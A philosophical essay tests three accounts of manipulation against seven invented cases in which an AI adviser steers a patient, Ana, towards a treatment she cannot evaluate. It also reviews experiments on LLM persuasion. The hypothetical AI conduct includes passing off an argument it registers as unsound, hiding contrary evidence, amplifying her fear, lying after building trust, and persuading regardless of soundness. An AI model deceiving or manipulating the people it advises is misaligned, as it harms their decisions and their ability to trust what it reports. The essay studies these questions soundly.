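# Bypassing, trickery and vulnerability accounts of manipulation when an AI reasons beyond what a person can check

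## Three accounts of manipulation and seven test cases

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, feel or do that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and people usually use the word as a criticism. For a long time philosophers treated it as a side issue in discussions of consent, especially in medical ethics, because a patient manipulated into agreeing does not seem to have properly agreed. Advertising, political campaigns, online platforms and "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people towards better decisions) have since drawn much more attention to manipulation, but there is still no agreed definition of it.

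The rival definitions of manipulation grew out of examples about spouses, colleagues, salesmen and politicians. The targets in these examples have roughly the same abilities as their manipulators and could in principle have seen through the tricks. The examples don't cover an AI system whose reasoning the person cannot check, and it is not obvious which definitions still give sensible answers in that case.

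### Between coercion and rational persuasion

Suppose Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. He has tried and failed to persuade her with reasons, and he is unwilling to force her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics he could still use. He could exaggerate the advantages of X, make Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. He could also heighten her fear of some aspect of Y until she changes her mind. People ordinarily call all of these tactics manipulation, though a worked-out theory might exclude one or two.

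Coercion differs from these tactics because it works on the person's options. A robber with a gun leaves his victim's reasoning intact and makes one of the choices unbearable; on one common way of drawing the line, the incentive is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. Rational persuasion leaves the options alone and works through reasons. The philosopher Robin McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, takes over a definition with four conditions from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude when

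- A brings it about that B adopts it,
- A does so only by giving B reasons for it,
- B adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons, and
- A intends all of this.

The condition about recognising reasons is hard to apply when an AI adviser gives someone an argument she cannot assess. If she accepts the conclusion because of that argument, she has received reasons in some sense, but it is unclear how far she has recognised them.

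Influence can fall between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give a medical example in their 1986 book on informed consent, which contains one of the first long philosophical discussions of manipulation. A doctor who wants a patient to take a drug makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses, and he takes it to stay on good terms with her. She has not persuaded him, because he was never convinced that taking the drug was best. She has not coerced him either, because refusing would have been awkward and hard, but not overwhelmingly so.

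Some influences that are neither coercion nor rational persuasion are not manipulation either. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make a better impression than one good suit rationally supports, but hardly anyone would say that he manipulates the interviewer. The accounts disagree about what else makes an influence manipulative.

The word also covers two different strategies. Robert Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, illustrates them with a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow about a man, Smith, who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. The admitting officer turns him away. Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene, and the police talk him down and bring him back to the clinic with a recommendation that he stay the night. Smith manipulated the police by changing what they believed about him. He manipulated the admitting officer without needing to change her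 beliefs, by leaving her no workable alternative. Noggle calls the first strategy psychological manipulation and the second situational manipulation. Only psychological manipulation is relevant from here on, because the AI in the cases below changes what the person thinks and feels about her options, not the options themselves.

### Which influences are manipulative, and why manipulation is wrong

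A theory of manipulation should answer two questions that are easily confused. The identification question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and what makes it wrong when it is.

Manipulation can be justified, and it can benefit its target. Suppose Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, her interrogator, plays on her emotions until she reveals its location. Most people would say that he manipulated her and that he was right to. Now suppose instead that Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses an underhand tactic to stop her. She is better off, and the tactic may even protect a decision she made freely. Still, an honest way of helping her seems preferable, if Irving had one. Harm to the target therefore cannot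 be what makes an influence manipulative, and it is doubtful that harm is the only thing that makes manipulation wrong.

Defining manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is wrongful homicide, would merge the question of what manipulation is with the question of whether it is wrong. Few philosophers define it this way. Allen Wood objects that such definitions assume a verdict instead of arguing for it. He thinks we would do better to identify some objective fact about the influence first, and then ask whether that fact is a reason to condemn it. Still, the answer to one question limits the plausible answers to the other. If manipulation were every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and were always absolutely wrong, nobody could ever permissibly influence anyone except by argument, which almost no one believes.

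All the verdicts below answer the identification question. To call one of the AI's actions manipulative leaves open whether it was justified on balance.

### The three accounts

On the bypassing account, manipulation is influence that goes around the person's rational deliberation. Joseph Raz similarly wrote that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions. Moti Gorin holds a related view, on which influence that works through the person's reasoning can still be manipulative if it deliberately fails to track reasons.

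On the trickery account, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. In Noggle's 1996 version, a false belief, an excessive fear and attention fixed on something irrelevant are all failures of the same general type.

On the vulnerability account, manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides, such as a known fear or a habit of going along with the crowd. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about digital technology, defend a version in which the influence must also be hidden from the person.

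Accounts of manipulation can also be grouped in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has pressure in place of vulnerability, and it lists Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum among those who define manipulation as covert influence. But vulnerability and pressure overlap a good deal. Rudinow counted pressure as manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Vulnerability is also more useful for thinking about AI advice, where forms of pressure such as nagging and sulking are not the main worry.

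### The gap between what an AI can assess and what a person can

A capability asymmetry ("the gap") exists when an AI can produce and assess reasoning that a person cannot evaluate on its merits. Whether a gap exists depends on the person, the subject and the time available. For example, a pocket calculator doesn't create a gap for someone willing to do the long division.

An AI's reasoning can go beyond what a person can check in three ways. She may be unable to follow the steps. She may follow every step and still be unable to find the flaw. Or she may follow the steps easily but have no way of knowing what the AI left out.

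Professional mathematicians ran into all of these in October 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some results also came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42% of the 372, or about 156 results. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the figure as about 42% of the main results. For the rest, readers had only the written argument.

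Where a Lean proof exists, the computer confirms only that the formal conclusion follows. Someone must still check that this conclusion is the one mathematicians were asking about, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had done so four days after the release. A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Earlier, in September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a correct solution, though it differs from the one in the paper.

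On steps that nobody can follow, a mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The writer also asked one of OpenAI's own public models about a high-profile result, and the model answered that the result was a serious hallucination. That does not help much, because someone who cannot assess the proof is no better able to judge which of the two AI systems to believe.

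The release also contained hidden flaws. One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised fourteen more. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the part of the collection without Lean proofs. The error was found quickly, so people were able to detect it, but a wrong sign is the kind of mistake a competent reader can miss.

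Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI published the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, an outsider cannot easily judge how much to trust a typical unverified proof.

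The release is a concrete example of the gap between what an AI can reason through and what a person can check, even in the field where machine checking works best. That does not make it a case of manipulation. Lean proofs covered 42% of the release, but a patient comparing two treatments has no such proof for anything she hears.

### Ana's choice

Ana has a serious illness and must choose between treatment X and treatment Y. An AI has gone through her records, her scans and the published trials. Neither she nor any doctor she can reach in time can evaluate its analysis. In every version, the AI recommends X and Ana chooses X. The versions differ in how the AI gets her to choose X and, where it matters, in whether X is the better treatment.

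Some versions mention what the AI "registers". Here, an AI registers an argument as unsound if it has an internal state that marks the argument as unsound and affects its other outputs. For instance, the system would fail the same argument if asked to grade it for an expert. The word stands in for "knows" without requiring the AI to have beliefs.

- **Case 1, sound argument.** X is the better treatment. The AI gives Ana a sound argument for it and warns her honestly that she cannot check the argument and would be relying on the AI.
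- **Case 2, hidden flaw.** X is the worse treatment. The AI gives Ana an argument for it that the AI registers as unsound. The language is neutral throughout, and the flaw is beyond her ability to find.
- **Case 3, selected truths.** Everything that the AI tells Ana is true. It omits the contrary evidence, and with that evidence on the table the case for X would look much weaker than it does to her.
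- **Case 4, substitute argument.** X is in fact the better treatment, but the argument that shows this is too hard for Ana. The AI gives her a simple argument that it registers as invalid, and the simple argument convinces her.
- **Case 5, trained for agreement.** The developers trained the system to win agreement. Its arguments vary with what persuades the listener and not with what is sound. Nothing in the system registers this particular argument as good or bad.
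- **Case 6, heightened fear.** Ana's mother died under anaesthetic, and the AI has this from the records. Y involves an operation. The AI dwells on the anaesthetic until Ana's fear of Y is far greater than the risk warrants.
- **Case 7, misused trust.** For months the AI has told Ana things that she could check, and every one of them was true. Now it makes one claim that she cannot check and that it registers as false, and she chooses X because of it.

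The cases were invented to compare the accounts, and no one has tested people's reactions to them.

### Anchoring the verdicts

Nobody has much experience with advisers far beyond human ability, so gut reactions to them are probably not very reliable. It is safer to start with a familiar case, replacing the AI with a human adviser and Ana with the adviser's equal. They could be two doctors with the same training, one of whom is ill. We first judge the adviser's conduct in that case. We then widen the gap in ability, so that the adviser becomes a specialist talking to a layperson and then an AI that no specialist can follow, but does the same thing for the same purpose each time. If only Ana's chance of catching it has changed, the verdict should stay the same, because a trick is still dishonest when the victim can no longer detect it.

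Widening the gap can legitimately change a verdict when it removes something that made the conduct fair. Some conduct is acceptable between equals because the other person can answer back. Two lawyers in court can each present one side because each supplies what the other leaves out. The same one-sided speech looks much worse when the listener has no lawyer and cannot fill in the rest. To avoid this complication, Ana's cases keep the adviser's role fixed as part of the conduct. She asked for advice, and however wide the gap is, the adviser is supposed to advise her, not argue for one side.

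Case 1 needs a slightly different starting point, because an equal could check the argument, which would make the warning false. The closest human equivalent is a specialist telling a patient, "I recommend X, the reasons are technical, and you would be taking my word for it." If Ana agrees, she does so at least partly by deference, which means accepting a claim because its source is reliable and not because one has assessed the argument for it, as people routinely do with pharmacists and structural engineers. Honest medical advice is not manipulation, so an account should not classify Case 1 as manipulation either. Case 1 also serves as a control for detecting any account that catches all the bad cases by condemning all influence across the gap.

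The verdict on Case 3 has support in the literature. McKenna describes a historian who argues for a favourite figure by citing only the facts that flatter that figure. The historian may say only true things in a sober style, and may even technically meet the definition of rational persuasion, but McKenna still calls him clearly manipulative. The political theorist Alan Ware, whose account Noggle summarises, gives withholding information as his example of how one person can structure another's choice. We would also call a doctor manipulative if he showed a sick friend and fellow doctor only the favourable trials, even if the friend could look up the others.

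Case 6 is almost the last tactic on Irving's list, and it does not need any false statement. The "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election shows this. A small child counts flowers, a nuclear explosion follows, and the voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater might start a nuclear war. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in that appeal to fear, yet commentators often treat the advertisement as a model example of manipulation. An adviser who knew how a friend's mother had died and used it to appeal to the friend's fear would get the same judgment, so Case 6 should count as manipulative.

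Cases 2 and 7 should also count as manipulation, though some people would object to the word. On their view, an adviser who passes off an argument he knows to be bad, or lies after months of honesty, is deceiving his friend, and deception is a separate wrong. Many defenders of the trickery account treat deception as one variety of manipulation, while other philosophers hold that outright lying, like coercion, is something different. The objection is stronger against Case 7, where the AI asserts something false, than against Case 2, where every premise might be true and the fault might lie in an inference. But in both cases the adviser also relies on something about the listener, either her inability to see the flaw or the trust he has built up. That seems enough reason to expect an account of manipulation to address both cases, and anyone who prefers the other label can read the verdict as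 "manipulative or deceptive".

Cases 4 and 5 have no agreed verdict to test the accounts against. Doctors sometimes give patients a simple explanation of a drug that isn't quite accurate. If the drug is the right one, many people don't mind, but others would be annoyed to find out, even after a full recovery. The AI in Case 4 does more than simplify, which matters because a simplified argument leaves out detail but still supports its conclusion, whereas Ana's argument gives no support to the conclusion she draws from it. On the other hand, the sound argument was never available to her, and without the bad one she might have chosen Y. Reasonable people weigh these considerations differently, so no account should be judged worse merely for its verdict on Case 4.

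Case 5 is unresolved for a different reason. A salesman who says whatever closes the sale, without caring whether it is true, strikes most people as manipulative. But he has a purpose and could have cared about the truth. It is unclear what in a trained system corresponds to that purpose or that ability to care, and the argument the system produces here might even be a good one.

An account can fail on these cases in two ways. It can imply the wrong verdict, for example that Case 1 is manipulation or that Case 2 is not. Or its verdict can depend on a fact that nobody in Ana's position, and perhaps nobody at all, can find out. The second failure is rare between equals, because people are fairly good at working out what a colleague was trying to do, but it may be the usual one with an AI.

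The case descriptions also give the trickery account an advantage. Some versions of that account turn on what the influencer regards as a false belief or a bad reason, and the descriptions of Cases 2, 4 and 7 state this, or the nearest thing to it that an AI can have. Defenders of the bypassing account need to know what went on in Ana's deliberation, and defenders of the vulnerability account need to know which weakness the influence worked through. Outside Case 6, the descriptions include less of this information. Case 5 offsets the advantage slightly, because the AI in that case registers nothing about the argument's quality. With a real system, the trickery account would lose this advantage, because somebody would first have to find out what the system registers.

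## Manipulation as influence that goes around reasoning

Many writers say that manipulation "bypasses" rational deliberation, which is a natural thought because manipulation is not rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they don't always make clear whether they mean this as a definition or just as a remark about manipulation. As a definition, it has three forms. In the strict form, deliberation plays no part in what the person does. In the covert form, the person doesn't notice the influence. In the loose form, something non-rational enters the person's deliberation.

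### The strict form: deliberation plays no part

If subliminal advertising worked the way people commonly imagine, a message urging viewers to drink Coke would flash up too briefly for anyone to see, and a viewer would buy one without having weighed anything. Hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, as popularly portrayed, would work in the same way. The real techniques are almost certainly far weaker, but the imaginary ones show what bypassing reasoning completely would be. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, takes a similar example from Alfred Mele, in which a dean who wants a lecturer, Beth, to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into having the values of an industrious scholar.

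These influences bypass all of the person's rational capacities. Gorin defines these as the capacities to assess and revise beliefs by basic logic, weigh options against one's own beliefs and values, adjust to new information, and act on the resulting judgment. One way to check whether they played a part is to change the reasons. Someone who is deliberating will respond differently if the message gives her a reason she can see is bad, or if she then learns something that undercuts that reason, whereas a hypnotised person would respond the same way.

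The philosopher Eric Cave's work suggests a way to extend the strict form to unconscious motives. He distinguishes a person's "concerns", the things she consciously favours, from motives she is unaware of, and he uses "motive manipulation" for influence that engages the unconscious motives. For example, a salesman might play on a customer's unrecognised wish to impress his father. This is harder to detect, because the customer cannot report the motive and an observer would have to infer it from his behaviour. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

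Almost nothing meets the strict form of the definition. None of Irving's ten tactics completely bypasses Tonya's deliberation. If he makes her feel guilty, she thinks about what she owes him, and if he nags, she may decide that doing X is less tiresome than more nagging. A definition that excludes guilt trips and nagging doesn't match how people use the word "manipulation".

### The covert form: influence that escapes notice

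In 1981 Alan Ware described manipulation as covert, meaning that the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler later offered a more exact condition. Someone manipulates a person if they set off a chain of events to change her behaviour, and the chain works "only because the person is unaware" of it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of hidden influence is similar. However much the person deliberates, she cannot take into account an influence she hasn't noticed.

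Gorin has a medical case that fits this well, although he uses it for a different purpose. A ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, insists on an expensive treatment that her doctor does not intend to provide. He could truthfully say that 90 per cent of patients survive it. Instead he says, just as truthfully, that 10 per cent do not, and she decides that it is too risky. She heard every word and thought about it, but she did not realise that the wording had changed her decision.

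Strudler's "only because" also gives us a test, which is to tell the person about the influence and see whether it still works. If Ms Jackson would ask for the treatment again after learning how the doctor chose his figure, the influence was covert.

Guilt trips and nagging fail this test too, since they are hard to miss. Some philosophers have replied that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Iago does hide his intention, posing as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him, but a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone hides neither her method nor her aim. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to plausibly deny his intention. The teenager can't do that either, though her nagging may still work.

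### The loose form: non-rational influence

Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" suggests a looser account. One way to develop it is that the manipulator introduces non-rational influences into deliberation, so guilt trips now count as manipulation. The person still deliberates, and she may know exactly what the manipulator is doing, but something other than reasons helps settle the outcome.

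If all non-rational influence is manipulation, then many ordinary ways of influencing people are manipulation. Photographs of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing he didn't know, but they are not obviously manipulative. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks us to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, which is partly an appeal to feeling. A job applicant who wears a good suit is trying to influence the interviewer through his appearance.

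A defender could reply that emotions are part of reason, so appeals to them can be rational persuasion. This deals with the cigarette packet example, but we still need to know which appeals to emotion are manipulative, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to answer. To tell whether an influence is non-rational in the objectionable sense, we would already need a standard for how much fear, guilt or admiration a situation deserves. Raz's definition uses the word "pervert", which means to make worse, but he does not say what counts as worse. Jason Hanna, Massimo Renzo and Gorin, in his later work, each try to say what does, and on their accounts manipulation need not go around the person's reasoning.

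### A candidate who quotes Scripture

Gorin's counterexample to the strict form is a case he calls Election. Jones is running for US president and needs the support of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture while arguing for his platform, although he is very sceptical that God exists or that Scripture is true. If the quotations are a large part of why some of these voters choose him, he has plausibly manipulated them.

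But this tactic works through the voters' rational capacities from beginning to end. A voter hears the quotation and infers that Jones is like her in a way that matters to her. Given her values, that is a reason to vote for him, so she does. Jones relies on her to make this inference. If he thought these voters couldn't see an apparent reason in his words, he would have no motive to quote the Bible to them.

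The natural fallback is that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning without bypassing it, since he wanted them to vote in a way they probably wouldn't if they were better informed. This may well be right, but it is a complaint about the information the voters were given to reason from. The Election case is a weaker objection to the covert form, because the voters notice the quotations but don't know that Jones disbelieves them, and the tactic would presumably fail if they found out.

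### What the three forms imply about Ana

Suppose that in Case 2 (hidden flaw) Ana reads the argument twice, asks the AI several questions, compares the answers with what she knows about her illness and decides on X. She is using every capacity on Gorin's list. She would have noticed obvious nonsense from the AI, and she would have changed her mind if she had learned that the trials were fraudulent. So Case 2 is not manipulation on the strict form. Neither is Case 3 (selected truths), where she may reason well from the true statements she has.

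The strict form also classifies Case 1 (sound argument) as not manipulative. This is correct, but it is only weak support for the strict form, which gives the same answer in all seven cases. In Case 6 (heightened fear), Ana's fear is part of her deliberation, and in Case 7 (misused trust), she reasons partly from the AI's good record.

The strict form also fails for Jones and his voters, who are equals, so the gap does not cause the failure here, but it does make it more serious. A doctor who thinks carefully about a colleague's bad argument has a fair chance of catching the mistake, so he gets some protection from the fact that his colleague had to go through his reasoning. Ana may think just as carefully and get no protection, because she cannot find the flaw.

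Whether the covert form does better depends on what counts as the influence. If it is only the text that the AI shows Ana, nothing is hidden, and Cases 2 and 3 again count as not manipulative. If it also includes how the AI chose the text, Ana is unaware of an important part of it. An AI that added "I register this argument as unsound" or "I have left out the contrary trials" would probably lose her agreement. On this wider reading, Strudler's condition covers Cases 2, 3 and 7, and also Case 4 (substitute argument), on which there is no agreed verdict. It doesn't cover Case 1, because Ana probably wouldn't change her mind if she learned that the AI considers its argument sound.

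This is probably the best result that any form of bypassing achieves, but it has problems. Ware's wording makes Case 1 look more like manipulation than Strudler's does, because Ana in a sense does not understand what is influencing her when she cannot follow the argument. The AI's warning helps here, since she knows that she is taking its word. Case 6 is harder because Ana could learn exactly why the AI keeps returning to the anaesthetic and remain terrified, in which case the influence did not depend on her ignorance. Strudler calls his condition sufficient "even though not exhaustive", so Case 6 could fail to meet it and still be manipulation, which leaves us without a verdict. In Case 5 (trained for agreement), the answer depends on whether Ana would still accept the argument after hearing how the developers trained the system, and some people would.

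On the wider reading, we also need to find out what the AI registered and what it left out, because those facts decide whether it manipulated Ana. The bypassing account was supposed to make that depend on what happened in her deliberation.

On the loose form, Case 6 is clearly manipulation, since Ana's fear goes far beyond what the risk warrants. The loose form has trouble with cases where Ana defers to the AI. She accepts a recommendation in Case 1 at least partly because she trusts the AI, and she accepts a false claim in Case 7 for the same reason. If trusting a source whose argument one can't assess is a non-rational influence, then Case 1 is manipulation, and so is most honest medical advice. If such trust is rational, then nothing non-rational has entered Ana's deliberation in Case 7, where her trust rests on months of claims that she could check. Ana's side of the two cases is too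 similar for an account based only on her side to distinguish them.

### How AI persuades in experiments

The strict and loose forms both depend on what happens in a person's mind while an AI persuades her, and some experiments now bear on this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation of up to ten turns, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

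Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Models told to recast the issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, a technique from the psychology of persuasion, did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only about 0.4 points, and using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6. Each additional checkable factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

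Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but for GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use information and 78 per cent with the other instructions. The evidence suggests that the inaccurate claims were not what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Once they took the total number of claims into account, the number of false ones also made no detectable difference to persuasion. The falsehoods look like a by-product of producing so many claims.

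A second project compared AI with skilled people. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), had found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, though it included few studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points, and more persuasive than professional canvassers, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save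 the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and talking to the AI raised them by about 21 pence.

To find out why the AI won, Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Participants also thought the limited AI had weaker arguments and taught them less. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

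So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. This is very different from subliminal advertising, and it is evidence that the strict form does not describe ordinary AI persuasion.

### Assessing the facts or being impressed by them

In the newsletter essay *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes the 2025 results as good news for human rationality. He argues that there are no magic words, that the models cite evidence and make arguments as any of us would, and that people will stop trusting them if they start to produce lies.

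Some of the evidence supports him. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) studied conversations in which an AI talks people out of conspiracy theories, removing one feature at a time. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds did not weaken the effect, nor did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. The advance notice is a partial version of Strudler's test, and the influence passed it because participants changed their minds even though they knew what the AI was trying to do.

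However, a fact can persuade someone who hasn't assessed it. A listener who hears thirty statistics may think through each of them, or she may conclude that anyone with thirty statistics must know the subject. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in which people who were apparently relying on such shortcuts agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Noticing whether arguments are any good usually takes more careful thought than noticing how many there are.

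Removing the facts, as Costello and colleagues did, does not separate these explanations, because it removes both the material a careful listener would assess and the display of knowledge that would impress a careless one. Halving the replies is more informative. If length alone explained the persuasion, shorter replies should have persuaded less. But half of a long reply can still look expert, and it may contain nearly as many facts. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the effect did fall when the AI's messages were cut to about a fifth of their length.

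Changing the label on the source doesn't rule out deference either. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, an experiment with 955 people, shows that participants need not believe they are talking to a machine to be persuaded, but they may have deferred to the supposed expert instead. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so general faith in computers is unlikely to explain their result. A long, instant, fact-filled answer could still impress people, whoever they thought had written it.

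The findings on accuracy are the most worrying for Stafford's reading. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). True and false claims were equally associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories.

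The participants may still have been reasoning. Someone can reason carefully from a false statistic, and nobody can check 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports that persuaders arguing for the truth had an advantage, though only in conversation and only among people who were already confident. The advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones.

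Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so how long the effects last is another clue. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect had therefore not faded faster than theirs. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the AI had merely overwhelmed people, because so little of either effect was left.

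Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener is open to, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Listeners would be responding to the number of claims rather than their content only if the last explanation is right. Even then, it would be unclear whether the influence counts as manipulation on the bypassing account, because taking expertise as a sign of truth is often sensible and is close to what Ana does in Case 1.

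A better experiment would vary the quality of the arguments while keeping their number fixed, and test whether participants prefer the good ones. This works only if participants can notice the flaws. In Case 2, Ana would accept the argument whether she weighed every step or was simply impressed by the length of the analysis, so her answers wouldn't show which she had done. To find out, someone would have to test her on easier arguments with mistakes she could catch, and then guess that she treated the hard one the same way.

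## Manipulation as interference with responding to reasons

The religious voters in Gorin's Election case reasoned throughout, yet something went wrong with their reasoning. Building on this, Hanna, Gorin and Renzo each defend a revised view on which manipulation can work through a person's deliberation, as long as it makes her respond worse to the reasons there are.

### Hanna, Gorin and Renzo

Hanna (2015) defines manipulation, or at least some of it, as the intentional use of nonrational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This condition resolves an example that was a problem for the loose form of the bypassing account. If the photograph of diseased lungs makes a smoker take a known risk as seriously as it deserves, he is deliberating better. McKenna has a similar example, a video of a factory farm with hardly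 any narration. The video doesn't state any reasons, but someone who changes her mind after watching it may respond just as rationally as someone who read an argument. Hanna's definition doesn't count either influence as manipulation, but it does count Case 6 (heightened fear), because the AI's dwelling on the anaesthetic leads Ana to treat a small risk as a large one.

Case 2 (hidden flaw) is harder for Hanna because the AI uses only arguments, which are the standard rational means of influence. A defender could say that an argument the AI knows to be bad only looks like a rational means. That seems fair, but it stretches "nonrational" to cover anything that fails to supply a real reason.

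Gorin's later definition, from 2018, describes manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and doesn't mention nonrational means. On a natural reading, an influence tracks reasons if it would change when the reasons changed. An honest adviser who recommends X because the reasons favour it would recommend Y if they favoured Y. Jones, by contrast, would quote Scripture to his voters whether or not he thought it was true.

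This moves the fault from the target's deliberation to how the influencer chooses what to say, so someone can manipulate with a good argument. Suppose an adviser is determined to get a friend to choose X and would say anything that worked, and a sound argument happens to work. The friend has a good reason for her choice, but the adviser was not guided by whether the argument gave her one.

Renzo's 2025 version returns the focus to the target's deliberation. On his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to her reasons for action, in order to make her fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. NUS Law's *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, an announcement of a lecture by Renzo, outlines his approach. He first describes how a well-functioning autonomous agent should ideally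 make decisions, then identifies manipulation as a distinctive kind of interference with that process.

In earlier work on war, Renzo discusses governments that fight for financial or strategic advantage but hide this aim because the public would not support it. Citizens may think hard about the justification they are given instead. The government relies on them to think about it, much as Jones relies on his voters to draw an inference.

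By Renzo's clause about wrong reasons, the AI manipulates Ana in Case 4 (substitute argument), because she chooses X, the better treatment, on the basis of an invalid argument. Hanna's definition gives no clear answer, because it doesn't specify what Ana's deliberation has to be worse than. If the AI had said nothing, Ana might have chosen Y for reasons no better than the ones she has now, so the invalid argument doesn't seem to make her deliberation worse than silence would have. It does seem to make her deliberation worse than if the AI had said "the real argument is too hard to explain, and you would have to take my word for it", because she could then have chosen X for a good reason.

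Case 3 (selected truths) has the same problem. Ana knows more than she did before the AI spoke, but less than she would have known if it had told her everything. The missing comparison could be with what Christian Tarsney calls semi-ideal conditions, in which the person has all the relevant information and enough time to deliberate.

### Which reasons count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that the view is hard to evaluate until its defenders say which kind of reasons a manipulator interferes with. Philosophers distinguish objective, subjective, procedural, moral and prudential reasons, among others. In Ana's case, "reasons" could mean the facts about the treatments, the evidence she has, or whatever she takes to be a reason.

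If reasons are facts, Case 2 is manipulation because Y is the better treatment and the AI led Ana away from it. Case 3 doesn't specify which treatment is better. If X is better, then suppressing the contrary trials led Ana to the better treatment, and the facts alone imply that the AI didn't manipulate her. That is odd, because we don't wait to find out which drug works before judging a doctor who shows his friend only the favourable trials. Renzo can avoid this result by saying that Ana chose X for the wrong reason, because she thinks the evidence is much more one-sided than it is.

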